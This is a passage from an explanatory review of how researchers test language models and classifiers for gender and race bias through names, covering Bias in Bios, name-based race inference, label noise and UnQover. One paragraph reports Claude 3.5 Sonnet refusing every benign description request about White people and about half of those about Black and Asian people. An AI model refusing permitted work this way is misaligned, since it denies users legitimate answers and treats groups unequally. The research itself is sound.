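If the true effect is 10 points, $b = 0.6$ and $w = 0.05$, the audit will find a gap of 5.5 points. Another audit of the same employers with $b = 0.9$ and the same $w$ would find a gap of 8.5 points. Two studies can report different amounts of discrimination only because one used more recognisable names.

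### What models infer

Tonneau and colleagues ran a similar check on three language models. They put a name in a note before a user's question and asked the model whether the user was Black, White or of unknown race. Depending on the list of names, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered "Black" for 8.6% to 35.6% of the prompts with Black names, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B did so for 4.7% to 11.2%. The third model, OLMo2-7B, answered "White" almost every time. When the researchers wrote in the note that the user was Black, GPT-5.2 and Llama answered correctly more than 99% of the time.

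These low rates don't show that the models have learned little about names, since a model can associate a name with a group without labeling a user from it. In Inoshita (2026), *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, GPT-4.1-mini picked the right nationality out of 99 for up to 77.6% of names, while the best classifier trained for the task reached 48.1%. Inoshita used full names, which carry more information than a first name, and some of the people may have appeared in the model's training data. The model also had to give nationalities, with no option like "unknown".

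Some evidence suggests that the race a model infers matters for the advice it gives. Tonneau and colleagues tested how each model's answers were related to the race a cue was meant to signal and to the race the model inferred. For GPT-5.2's salary advice, inferred race was associated with a difference of $1,239, and intended race with a difference of $238, which could easily be due to chance. Inferred race was a significant predictor in seven of the nine combinations of model and task. But the analysis also covers cues other than names, including plain statements of race, so it is weaker evidence about names alone.

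Black names from different lists produced nearly the same pattern of changes in advice across prompts, with a correlation of about 0.99. But the correlation between Black and White names was also about 0.99. Adding any name seems to have changed the answers in much the same way, so the agreement between lists is weak evidence that they signal race equally well.

To interpret a null result, researchers should therefore check which gender and race the same model assigns to each name, using the same kind of prompt. If it almost never answers "Black", the null result may only mean that the names failed to signal race. The model's answers don't directly show its internal processing, so a low rate of "Black" answers can't prove that the names had no racial effect.

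### When the name labels a real person

Name lists are also used to guess how real people identify by gender or race when their records don't state it. The errors can be very large. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, surveyed people who had published in sociology, economics and communication journals. They compared what 19,924 scholars said about themselves with predictions from four tools for gender and four for race or ethnicity.

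*Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reports error rates from 4.6% to 86% depending on the tool, and up to 100% for particular subgroups. The tools for race and ethnicity were wrong for 55% to 75% of the scholars who identified as Filipino, Black, or Middle Eastern and North African, but for fewer than 10% of those who identified as white, Chinese or Korean. A low overall error rate can hide these differences if most people in the sample are white.

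The figures don't apply to name-substitution tests, because the tools had to label everyone, while a test can be limited to the most distinctive names. They are more relevant to any attempt to add race labels to a set of real biographies.

Gautam and colleagues object to the practice on several grounds. Nobody can know the error rate without asking the people concerned, and an error rate for American social scientists is little guide to the rate for users in India. Some names don't clearly fit one group. If a tool labels everyone called Miaoran as female because 60% of them are, it is always wrong about the other 40%, but if it drops them, the remaining sample no longer represents the population. Tools that infer gender from names also often misgender transgender people, and those that infer religion or ethnicity can help a government target a minority.

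Their conclusion depends on what the researcher wants to learn. They find it acceptable to show that a model associates the name Marius with "he". They find it only "marginally acceptable" to draw conclusions about gender bias from invented people with gendered names, since doing so reinforces the idea that names reveal gender. They reject any claim about real people based only on names.

Defenders of inferring gender and ethnicity from names reply that surveys are often impractical. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* (2026) uses names for this reason, but acknowledges that they don't reveal anyone's self-identified ethnicity or gender. Inferred labels may be good enough for rough totals if the errors are known and don't fall mainly on one group, but Lockhart and colleagues' results show that the errors often do fall mainly on one group.

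Name-substitution tests are easier to defend because they don't assign a gender or race to real people. They measure how a reader or a model responds to a name, which researchers can observe directly. Gautam and colleagues accept studies of perception, as long as researchers remember that perceptions differ between places and periods. The objection is therefore strong against a study that assigns a race to a real surgeon called Jordan, but much weaker against one that checks whether a model treats "Lakisha" as a Black woman's name and then compares its answers. It is stronger again when a study skips that check, as most of the audits in Gaddis's review did.

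### Names that don't fit the categories

A threshold of 0.5 forces every name into one of two genders. A higher threshold avoids this by dropping names like Alex, but then the test can't show how a model treats ambiguous names. It is better to keep such names and use the share of female bearers as a continuous scale, as An and colleagues did in their study of dietitians, although the shares still come from records that recognise only two sexes.

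A gender-neutral name also doesn't signal that someone is non-binary. Most people called Alex are women or men, and in one survey that Gautam and colleagues cite, only half of the gender-nonconforming people who had changed their names chose a gender-neutral one. Testing how a model treats non-binary people requires another cue, such as the pronoun "they" or a stated identity.

The gender of a name also varies by country. Andrea and Nicola are mostly boys' names in Italy and girls' names in Germany. Writing a name in the Latin alphabet can remove the gender signal, as it does for many Chinese names. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* (2026) concludes that accuracy figures from Western populations greatly understate the errors that tools make when inferring gender from names in multicultural data.

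Racial categories are even harder to apply across countries. Most lists use those of the US census, which treats Hispanic as an ethnicity. Field and colleagues, however, cite surveys in which two-thirds of Hispanic respondents considered being Hispanic part of their racial background. South Indian names often indicate caste, which no US database records. A study of hiring in Chennai that sorted names into White, Black, Hispanic and Asian would put almost everyone into one group and miss caste, which local employers notice.

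Even within the United States, "Asian" combines names with little in common. Roughly half of the 40 Asian men's names in *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* are Vietnamese, such as Khoa and Trung, and the rest include Rohit, Hyun and Qiang. The voter files probably contribute to the high Vietnamese share, since people of Vietnamese descent make up a larger share of Asian Americans in the South than in the country as a whole. If a model disfavoured these 40 names on average, it might be disfavouring only the Vietnamese ones, and a single score for "Asian" would hide that.

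## What can Bias in Bios show about race?

Bias in Bios doesn't record anybody's race. English pronouns reveal gender but not race, so every race result on the dataset depends on somebody's guess about each person's race. De-Arteaga and colleagues measured only gender bias, though they noted that occupation classifiers might also have biases involving race or socioeconomic status. LabHC's copy has columns for the text, occupation and gender but not the name, so anyone who wants to infer race from full names has to rebuild the dataset from the web archive.

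Romanov and colleagues inferred race in the 2019 paper that introduced the RMS gap. They were testing a way to reduce bias without race or gender labels, so they needed the labels only to check whether it worked.

### From two names to one label

They used two categories, "white" and "non-white", and called this an unrealistic simplification. For each person, they looked up the share of mortgage applicants with that first name who are white and the share of US residents with that surname who are white. They classified each name as white if its share was above 0.5. They then averaged the results for the two names and used the average as the probability of randomly assigning the person the label "white".

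Taken literally, the threshold turns each share into 1 or 0, so the average can only be 1, ½ or 0. A person then gets a definite label if their two names agree and a 50% chance of "white" if they don't. The paper doesn't say this explicitly, and the researchers may have averaged the raw shares instead. In that case, names with white shares of 0.9 and 0.2 would give a 55% chance of "white", which is hardly better than a coin flip.

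The method probably works worst for Black Americans. A Black man called Michael Johnson is counted as white because most people with either name are white, while a Black woman called Lakisha Johnson has an even chance of being counted as white. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Career Mobility Analysis* (2025) used a more elaborate classifier, trained on millions of full names, and still had this problem. The classifier's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered both by missing members of a group and by wrongly including others, was 0.89 for white people and 0.57 for Black people. The paper attributes the low score to surnames that Black and white Americans share. Romanov and colleagues' "non-white" group therefore probably includes too few Black people.

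### The measured gaps

Romanov and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier on the words of the biographies and measured race gaps in the same way as gender gaps. All figures are in percentage points:

| | RMS gender gap | RMS race gap | Largest gender gap | Largest race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 17.3 | 5.1 | 51.1 | 12.1 |
| Scrubbed text | 11.1 | 4.9 | 38.5 | 12.3 |

The race gap is less than a third of the gender gap in the full text and less than half of it after scrubbing. Scrubbing cut the gender gap by about a third but left the race gap almost unchanged. Removing pronouns shouldn't affect the race gap, since they don't indicate race. But scrubbing also removed first names, which can indicate race, so the result suggests that names contributed little to the race gap. The classifier ignored any word that occurred fewer than twenty times, which would have excluded many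 of the most distinctive names even without scrubbing.

Some of the 5.1 points must be due to chance. Suppose that the researchers tested on the full 99,335 biographies, that a fifth of the people in each occupation had the label "non-white", and that the classifier correctly classified 79% of people in every group. With the dataset's mix of occupations, chance alone would produce an RMS gap of about 3 points, or about 4 if only a tenth had the label. Subtracting the square of this chance gap from the square of 5.1 leaves a race gap of roughly 3 to 4 points. The same correction hardly changes a gender gap of 17.3 points.

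### A penalty based on names

Romanov and colleagues tested a method based on the idea that a classifier's confidence in a person's real occupation shouldn't depend on the person's name. They represented each name as the average of the fastText word vectors, or embeddings, of the first name and surname. These vectors carry information about race and gender without anyone having to label it. When they grouped the dataset's names into 12 clusters by their vectors, three clusters contained mostly "non-white" names, and one of these was mostly Asian.

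Training normally minimises a loss $\mathcal{L}$, a number that measures how badly the predictions fit the known occupations. The method adds a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoCL}}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and CoCL stands for "covariance constrained loss". For each occupation $c$, let $p_i$ be the probability that the classifier gives to person $i$'s real occupation and $n_i$ the vector for that person's name, with averages $\mu_p^c$ and $\mu_n^c$ over everybody in the occupation. Then

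$$l_c = \mathbb{E}_{i:\,y_i=c}\big[(p_i-\mu_p^c)\,(n_i-\mu_n^c)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{CoCL}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\lVert l_c\rVert$$

Since $n_i$ is a list of numbers, $l_c$ is a list of covariances, and its length $\lVert l_c\rVert$ is zero only if every covariance is zero. Suppose each name vector had just one number, −1 for half of the surgeons and +1 for the other half, and the classifier gave the two halves average probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. The covariance would be −0.1. To reduce the penalty, training has to bring the two averages closer together.

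A second version of the method compares the average probabilities between clusters of names. Both versions use names only in the training penalty, so the finished classifier doesn't need them. This matters in employment, where the law often restricts the use of race even to reduce bias.

On the biographies, the method reduced the gaps only slightly. With $\lambda = 1$, the covariance version lowered the RMS race gap from 5.1 to 4.8 points in the full text and from 4.9 to 4.7 in the scrubbed text. The gender gap fell from 17.3 to 16.8 in the full text and from 11.1 to 10.9 in the scrubbed text. The average TPR across occupations fell by only 0.3 points in the full text and 0.5 in the scrubbed text.

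The method did much better on a census-based dataset for predicting whether somebody earns more than $50,000 a year. With $\lambda = 2$, the race gap fell from 12.0 to 8.0 points and the gender gap from 29.9 to 16.3. Romanov and colleagues suggest that this task was easier because the data include race and gender explicitly and have far fewer variables. On the biographies, their classifier had a vocabulary of more than 11,000 words and overfitted, learning details of the training texts that didn't carry over to new ones. At $\lambda = 2$, the gender gap was only 5 points on the training biographies. The income dataset also had no names, so the researchers assigned first names to match each person's recorded race and gender. These names therefore indicated race much more reliably than names in real biographies do.

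### How wrong labels shrink a gap

Mixing some white people into the "non-white" group, and some non-white people into the "white" group, makes the two groups more alike. Here is an invented set of 1,000 people in one occupation, labelled by the coin-flip rule:

| Names | People | Really non-white | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both non-white | 100 | 90 | non-white |
| One of each | 200 | 100 | half get each label |
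| Both white | 700 | 30 | white |

The "non-white" label goes to 200 people, of whom 90 + 50 = 140, or 70%, are non-white. The "white" label goes to 800, of whom 50 + 30 = 80, or 10%, are non-white. If a model recognises 80% of the white people and 70% of the non-white people, the true gap is 10 points. The measured rates are

$$0.7 \times 70 + 0.3 \times 80 = 73 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1 \times 70 + 0.9 \times 80 = 79$$

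so the measured gap is 6 points. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, prove the general rule. If a share $\alpha$ of one labelled group and a share $\beta$ of the other really belong to the opposite group, then

$$\text{measured gap} = (1-\alpha-\beta)\times\text{true gap}$$

In the example, the factor is $1 - 0.3 - 0.1 = 0.6$. Leaving out the 200 people with mixed names would raise it to 0.86 but would also remove 100 of the 220 non-white people from the test.

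If label errors multiplied the true race gap by 0.6, the measured gap of 5.1 points would imply a true gap of 8.5 points, which is still only half the gender gap. For the two gaps to be equal, the factor would have to be about 0.29 in the full text or 0.44 in the scrubbed text, before allowing for chance. Labels that inaccurate are possible, but nobody has measured the error rates for these biographies.

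### When the rule fails

The rule assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to the model's mistakes. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) states the condition precisely: among people of the same true race and occupation, the assigned label must be independent of the model's prediction. For example, the model must recognise non-white surgeons with distinctive names as often as non-white surgeons with names like Michael Johnson.

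There are good reasons to doubt this. Distinctive names are more common in some social classes and among recent immigrants, whose biographies may mention different universities and employers. In the full-text version, the classifier's input also includes the first name that helped determine the label.

Suppose the model in the example recognises 60% of the people with two non-white names, whatever their race, and 80% of everyone else. The true gap between white and non-white people is then about 8 points, but the measured gap is 10. The labels now exaggerate the gap because they select exactly the people on whom the model does badly. If the model did worst on Black people with ordinary names, the measured gap would be too small, because most of those people would be labelled white.

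Exaggeration of this kind is a known problem in lending, where US regulators have estimated borrowers' race from surnames and addresses. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, explain it with a hypothetical lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and no one in a poor one. One group makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and 30% of the poor one, and the other group makes up the rest of each. The true gap between the groups' approval rates is 40 percentage points. An auditor who assigns everyone to the majority group in their neighbourhood would measure a gap of 100 points, whereas the shrinkage rule would predict 16.

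Noisy labels alone therefore don't justify calling a race gap "conservative." *Leveraging Large Language Models for Career Mobility Analysis* argues that its own estimates are conservative for this reason, but that is right only if the label errors are unrelated to the outcome.

### Is race bias smaller than gender bias?

The measured race gap is smaller than the gender gap, but gender was read almost directly, while race was a poor guess based on names. The category "non-white" can also hide gaps that point in opposite directions. If a model recognised Asian software engineers 8 percentage points more often than white ones and Black software engineers 8 points less often, a non-white group with equal numbers of each would show no gap. The name data also describe people in the United States, while the biographies come from English-language web pages from any country.

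This kind of classifier may still plausibly have a smaller gap for race than for gender. Most biographies contain "he" or "she", and few mention race, so a classifier that counts words has much less to learn from about race. The smaller gap would then reflect what people write in their biographies. A language model that has learned associations with names from billions of other pages could show race bias that this test misses. The data are compatible with a modest race gap or a fairly large one, so they don't show whether race or gender bias is greater.

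### Economic status and combined groups

Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*, added a different label to the biographies, for whether the person was based in a wealthy country. They used software to find places and institutions in each opening sentence, worked out the country from these, and classed it as wealthy or not using World Bank data. A manual check of more than 200 biographies found the label correct 93% of the time. Because the label reflects the country's wealth rather than the person's, a poor nurse in Boston would be classed as wealthy.

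The study tested whether a classifier that is fair to women and fair to people from poorer countries can still be unfair to women from poorer countries. Using only biographies of nurses and surgeons, it compared the overall true positive rate (TPR) with the rates for eight overlapping groups: each gender, each economic category, and the four combinations. With an ordinary BERT classifier, the groups differed from the overall rate by 10 points on average and by 35 in the worst case. Training a classifier with separate limits on the differences for gender and economic status reduced these figures to 4.1 and 13.4 points, with almost no loss of accuracy. Adding limits for the combinations brought no clear improvement.

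The worst-case figures may be mostly due to chance. Only 2.5% of the nurses came from poorer countries, and 13% of all nurses were men. If gender and country are unrelated among the nurses, the test set contained about ten male nurses from poorer countries, so the classification of each one would move that group's rate by about ten percentage points.

*Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) extended the economic labels to all 28 occupations, although only about 30% of the biographies received one. The training data included 221 rappers, of whom roughly two were women from poorer countries. The paper compared two snapshots of one classifier, taken after five and nine passes through the training data. For DJs, the earlier snapshot seemed biased by both economic status and gender, while the later one seemed roughly fair by economic status but biased by gender. With groups this small, such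 differences are poor evidence about the classifier.

The labels also look doubtful. In each of the 28 occupations, they classify between 12% and 19% of people as coming from poorer countries. For nurses the figure is 16%, compared with the 2.5% that Subramanian and colleagues reported for the same occupation. Real occupations would probably vary more, and labels assigned nearly at random would produce similarly uniform figures. Anyone who reuses the labels should first check a sample by hand.

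Neither study examines race in the biographies. Subramanian and colleagues used race labels only in a separate experiment on hate speech in tweets.

One dataset derived from Bias in Bios has ethnicity labels. Peña, Serna and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning*, built 24,000 synthetic job applications, each with a biography from Bias in Bios, invented qualifications and a photograph of a face. They matched the biography to the applicant's gender, but the applicant's ethnicity determines only the photograph. The labels therefore can't be used to measure how a model treats biographies by people of different races. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) uses these applications, which are divided equally among the ethnic groups, but tests only for gender bias.

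### Is there a dataset with self-reported race?

No public collection of biographies with self-reported race appears to exist. Field and colleagues found in 2021 that none of the datasets commonly used to study race in language software included self-reported race. A collection of tweets did, but few researchers had used it. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) surveys the datasets used in hiring research. One set of résumés has self-reported gender, and another has ethnicity labels based on where candidates studied and first worked.

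*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) came closer, with 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas, 45% of them from Black applicants. Self-reported race wasn't available, so the researchers judged race from interview videos, which gives observed race rather than racial identity. Like gender, race could still be predicted from the text after scrubbing. A simple classifier did so quite accurately even though the researchers had removed names, pronouns, colleges and other obvious signals.

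Researchers could get race labels for Bias in Bios by asking the people in it, as Lockhart and colleagues did with journal authors. They would need consent, since nobody in the dataset agreed to have their race recorded. A survey of a few thousand people would be enough to estimate how often name-based labels are wrong and whether those errors correlate with the model's mistakes. With labels for everyone, researchers could report separate results for each racial group, at least in the larger occupations. If 5.7% of the 3,407 surgeons in the test set were Black, as among US surgeons, there would be about 194 of them, and the gap between Black and white surgeons would have a standard error of about 3 points.

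## What occupations do models predict from a name?

The simplest tests give a model a name or a stated identity, without a biography, and ask for an occupation. These prompts have no correct answer, so researchers can't count errors or compute a TPR. They can only compare the answers for different groups, and they need some idea of what unbiased answers would look like.

### "The woman works as a ..."

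Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, ran this test on the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that continues whatever text it receives. Some of their openings stated an identity, as in "The Black woman works as a". These 28 openings used "man" or "woman", either alone or with an ethnicity, religion, sexuality or political affiliation, and the researchers collected 7,000 completions of each. They also wrote openings that gave only a first name, using 200 popular names, 20 for each gender from each of Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania, and collected 1,000 completions per name. A program then extracted the job titles from all 396,000 completions.

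GPT-2 predicted a narrower range of jobs for women than for men. Eight occupations made up half of the answers for "the woman", compared with sixteen for "the man". The most common were waitress (14%), nurse (11%) and maid (6%) for women, and security guard (8%), manager (5%) and waiter (4%) for men.

To find out which attributes mattered, Kirk and colleagues fitted 262 logistic regressions, one for each common job within each kind of identity:

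$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 W + \sum_c \gamma_c\, C_c + \sum_c \delta_c\, C_c W$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a completion names the job, $W$ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and $C_c$ is 1 if the prompt states category $c$, such as "Black". The last term captures any effect specific to a combination, such as Black women, beyond the separate effects of "Black" and "woman". The gender term was statistically significant in 59% to 71% of the regressions, depending on the kind of identity. It raised the pseudo-R², a measure of how well a regression explains the answers, by 3.3 percentage points on average. The combination terms were significant in about a third of cases and added only 0.4 points.

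Gender therefore mattered much more than its combinations with other attributes. These averages don't show that gender mattered more than ethnicity or religion alone, because they leave out the $\gamma$ terms. A stated religion could have a large effect. GPT-2 predicted that 4% of Buddhist men were monks, and Kirk and colleagues calculated that every Buddhist centre in the United States would need more than 70 monks to reach that figure. They suggest this is because writers seldom call somebody "a Buddhist man" unless his religion matters to what they are writing. The same explanation applies to any test that states people's identities.

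With names, GPT-2's answers stayed closer to those for a plain "man" or "woman". Kirk and colleagues found this partly reassuring, since a program that screens applications would usually see a name and no stated ethnicity. But GPT-2 may not have connected many of the names with a region, in which case the result reflects a weak signal and is little evidence of how GPT-2 treats people from that region.

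Kirk and colleagues also matched 44 of GPT-2's 50 most frequent jobs to US labour statistics for 2019, after reweighting the completions to reflect the real size of each group. Jobs with more women in the workforce generally had more women in the completions (Kendall's rank correlation was 0.63). The completions were somewhat less segregated by gender than the workforce. In jobs where fewer than a quarter of workers are women, they overstated women's share by 8.7 percentage points on average, and in jobs where more than three-quarters are women, they understated it by 6.5 points.

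Yet GPT-2 predicted "nurse" for 11% of women, while about 4% of employed women in the United States are nurses. This is compatible with the earlier result, which concerns the share of nurses who are women, not the share of women who are nurses. A model that predicts "nurse" too often for both women and men can get the first share right and still greatly overstate the second.

### Questions that the text cannot answer

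In a related test, Li, Khot and colleagues (2020), in *UnQovering Stereotyping Biases via Underspecified Questions*, gave models short texts about a man and a woman and asked which of them had a certain occupation. For example, "Gerald lives in the same city with Jennifer" is followed by "Who was a hunter?" Nothing in the text favours either person, so a consistent preference for Gerald must come from the model.

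The difficulty is that the model may prefer a name for reasons unrelated to hunting. Li and colleagues therefore asked each question in four ways, with the names in both orders and with the question negated. These are the scores that one model, RoBERTa, gave to each name, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Order of names | Question | Gerald | Jennifer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerald, Jennifer | Who was a hunter? | 0.26 | 0.73 |
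| Jennifer, Gerald | Who was a hunter? | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Gerald, Jennifer | Who can never be a hunter? | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Jennifer, Gerald | Who can never be a hunter? | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Judging by the first row alone, RoBERTa seems to think of Jennifer as the hunter. The second row reverses the answer merely by reversing the names. Li and colleagues' test, UnQover, combines all four rows. For a person $x$, let $\bar S(x,a)$ be the average score over both orders for the original question, and $\bar S(x,\bar a)$ the average for the negated one. Then

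$$B(x) = \bar S(x,a) - \bar S(x,\bar a), \qquad C(x_1,x_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[B(x_1) - B(x_2)\big]$$

For Gerald, $B$ is 0.40 − 0.235, or 0.165. For Jennifer it is 0.59 − 0.74, or −0.15. The comparative score $C$ is half the difference, about 0.16 in favour of Gerald as the hunter. (Li and colleagues print 0.31 for this example, which is the difference before the final halving.)

The subtraction fully removes both unwanted effects only when they add the same amount to the scores for both questions, which nobody can guarantee. If being named second adds 0.2 to anybody's score, it raises both averages for each person equally and drops out of $B$. If the model ignores the question and always gives Jennifer a higher score, her two averages are equal, so this preference adds nothing to $B$.

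Li and colleagues combined 70 women's names, 70 men's names, 70 occupations and four sentence templates into 1.4 million examples. They averaged $C$ over the templates and over each name's possible partners. They also counted how often each name won its comparisons, because a few very high scores could distort an average.

After training on a question-answering dataset called SQuAD, all five models tested from the BERT and RoBERTa families ranked nurse, model and dancer among the ten occupations most associated with women's names. In the larger BERT model, women's names scored 0.35 for nurse and 0.41 for secretary, and had the higher score in practically every comparison for both. Men's names scored 0.32 for politician.

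Those scores are smaller than the errors the method removes. In the larger RoBERTa model, reversing the order of the names changed a name's score by 0.57 on average, so an auditor using only the raw answers would mostly have measured word order.

A positive or negative score can still reflect both a model's general preference for men's or women's names and a stereotype about an occupation, such as nurse or hunter. The smallest model, DistilBERT, generally preferred men's names, since it favored them even for its most "female" occupation, with a score of −0.01. Comparing scores between occupations within the same model separates the general preference from the stereotype.

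*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes underspecified questions as a clean testbed for attributing bias. They are cleaner than a single forced choice, but a test that allows only two names as answers can't credit a chatbot for correctly replying that the text doesn't identify the hunter.

Newer small models still show order effects. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five open models which of two names best fitted a sentence, mostly about everyday life. The models were between 2.5 and 22 times as likely to pick the first name as the second. Bhetwal and colleagues randomised the order so that it would not favour one group, but a strong order effect also hides the effect of names. At odds of 22 to 1, a model picks the first name 96% of the time, and a preference that changed those odds by a factor of 1.5 would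 change that percentage by only two points. In a model with no order effect, the same preference would change the percentage by ten points.

### Stating a group or implying it

In *Protected group bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to suggest jobs for people with stated combinations of race, gender, religion and sexuality. Of nearly 12,000 answers, 84% named a job, 15% were non-committal (one said a Muslim trans woman could work "as anything"), and 1% were refusals. For Black trans women, GPT-3.5 mostly suggested jobs in advocacy and social work, many of them for LGBTQ+ organisations. Its suggestions for white trans women were more ordinary and included librarian and copywriter.

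Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, compared stated groups with groups implied by a name. They asked four models for a 200-word description of, for example, "a Hispanic man" or "Juan". The prompt asked for the person's occupation, class, religion, politics, sexual orientation and appearance. This table gives the most common occupation in the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini:

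| Group | Implied by a name | Stated |
|---|---|---|
| Men | graphic designer (48%) | teacher (54%) |
| Women | graphic designer (34%) | environmental scientist (44%) |
| White | social worker (44%) | software engineer (30%) |
| Black | community organizer (26%) | community organizer (64%) |
| Hispanic | graphic designer (28%) | community organizer (48%) |
| Asian | social worker (26%) | software engineer (92%) |

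GPT-4o-mini almost always wrote about a software engineer when the prompt stated that the person was Asian, but did so only 6% of the time when the prompt gave an Asian name instead. Kirk and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-2, but names don't always have the weaker effect. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 95% of people with men's names engineers, compared with 22% of people with women's names. When the prompt stated the gender instead, the figures were 100% and 80%, a much smaller difference.

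The figures for race are fragile because each group has 50 answers, five for each name, so a single unusual name supplies a tenth of its group's results. Some names also signalled more than race. Llama 3.1 70B answered "rabbi" for 24% of the prompts with White names, which suggests that it associated many of those names with Jewish people.

The prompt may have affected the occupations too. GPT-4o-mini described 93% of the people with men's names as gay or bisexual and nearly all of them as liberal. It evidently generated a very particular kind of person, and it may have produced so many social workers and graphic designers because those jobs fit that kind of person, more than because of the names.

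When the prompt stated a race, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every request about White people, 50% of those about Black people, 48% of those about Asian people and 4% of those about Hispanic people. This left no predictions for White people to compare with those for other groups. Each group had 25 requests about men and 25 about women. All the refusals in the Black group concerned men, and all those in the Asian group concerned women, so the remaining answers for these two groups are about 25 Black women, 25 Asian men and one Asian woman. Any difference between the two groups could be due to either gender or race.

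Dropping the refusals and comparing the remaining answers, as an automatic script might, would give a meaningless result here. It is better to report each group's refusal rate as a separate finding, since refusing half of the requests about one group and 4% of those about another is already unequal treatment. Comparing occupations then requires prompts that the model answers for everyone.

### 470 names in the same biographies

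For the experiment with the dietitian called Bonnie or Hunter, An and colleagues randomly drew 135 biographies of women and 135 of men for each of the 28 occupations in Bias in Bios. They put each of the 470 names into every biography, which produced 28 × 270 × 470 = 3,553,200 prompts per model and about 14 million for the four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B and Phi-3.5-mini).

The 470 names came from US Social Security and voter records and covered four racial and ethnic groups, but the analysis concerns gender. Each name had to meet a 90% threshold for race and a minimum frequency. Relatively few names that both women and men have, such as Dakota and Ivory, met these criteria, so most of the names are strongly gendered.

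Because every name goes into the same 270 biographies of an occupation, each name gets its own TPR. If Llama recognised 189 of the 270 dietitians when they were all called Bonnie, Bonnie's TPR for dietitian would be 70%. The "bias coefficient" of occupation $o$ is the correlation, over all names $n$, between the percentage of female bearers $F_n$ and the TPR:

$$r_o = \mathrm{corr}_n\big(F_n,\ \mathrm{TPR}_{n,o}\big)$$

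A coefficient near zero means recognition doesn't rise or fall steadily with the gender of the name. A positive coefficient means the model recognises people in that occupation more often when they have women's names.

For Llama, the coefficient was 0.68 for dietitian and −0.55 for pastor. Women make up 92.8% of the dietitians in Bias in Bios and 24.1% of the pastors, so in both cases the model did better when the name matched the gender that is more common in the job. One pastor's biography describes a writer of daily devotional books for sports fans. Llama predicted "pastor" when the name was Luis or Logan, and "journalist" when it was Alejandra or Khadijah. The text fits both jobs, and the name affects which one the model predicts, as with the confusions between surgeon and physician in De-Arteaga and colleagues' study.

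Bonnie and Hunter have exactly the same biographies, so differences in the texts can't produce this correlation, as they can an ordinary TPR gap. (Names differ in more than gender, which is a separate difficulty.)

Even without the original names and pronouns, the texts contain clues about their real subjects. The dietitian's biography mentions pregnancy and "becoming a new mom", which conflicts with the name Hunter. Some of the effect may come from this conflict and not from the name alone. Comparing the results for the women's biographies with those for the men's would show how much this matters.

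Like De-Arteaga and colleagues' correlation, the coefficient doesn't measure the size of the effect. If a model classified one of 270 dietitians' biographies correctly with every woman's name and incorrectly with every man's, and the name made no difference to the rest, the TPR would be only 0.4 percentage points higher for women's names, yet the coefficient would be close to 1.

The largest of the four models has 8 billion parameters, and An and colleagues leave open whether bigger ones behave in the same way.

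### Can researchers read the bias from inside the model?

All the tests so far use only the model's inputs and outputs. An and colleagues also looked for gender information in the vectors the model computes for each name, hoping these would explain its answers.

They first needed a direction in the model's vector space that corresponds to gender. They took nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he", collected 3,000 Wikipedia sentences for each word, and made a copy of every sentence with the word exchanged for its partner. For each word they averaged the vectors over all 6,000 contexts, and then subtracted the midpoint of its pair. Principal component analysis, a method that finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, gave them a gender direction $g$. The femininity of a name with vector $v_n$ is then the dot product

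$$f_n = v_n \cdot g$$

As a check, they trained simple classifiers to guess whether most bearers of a name are women. For Llama, a classifier was right 75.5% of the time using the whole vector for the name, 75.2% using only the number $f_n$, and 47.1% using a random direction. So the direction keeps nearly all the gender information that such a classifier can use in Llama, but the measure is still rough, since it misjudges about a quarter of the names. For Mistral, accuracy was noticeably lower with $f_n$ (67.8%) than with the whole vector (74.0%).

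The femininity of a name also depended on the text around it. When the person in a prompt was a nurse, the name's vector moved in the female direction and the model became more likely to answer that the person was female. Jobs held mostly by men had the opposite effect. In all the models except OLMo, strongly gendered names mostly kept their gender, while ambiguous ones shifted more. A name like Dakota may therefore act as a woman's name in a nurse's biography and a man's name in a comedian's. Even if a name-substitution test uses the same name in every biography, the gender the model associates with that name can vary.

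An and colleagues computed an "internal coefficient" for each occupation to measure how the vectors relate to the answers. For each name, they averaged the vector's femininity and the probability of the correct occupation over the 270 biographies, then computed the rank correlation between the two averages across all names. In Llama, the probability of "pastor" was higher for names with more masculine vectors, and that of "dietitian" was higher for names with more feminine ones, consistent with the model's answers.

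Across all 28 occupations, the internal coefficients agreed only moderately with the bias coefficients, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for Llama and 0.76 for Mistral. The internal measure missed bias in the answers for some occupations, such as nurse and journalist, and indicated bias for others where the answers showed none, such as physician and accountant.

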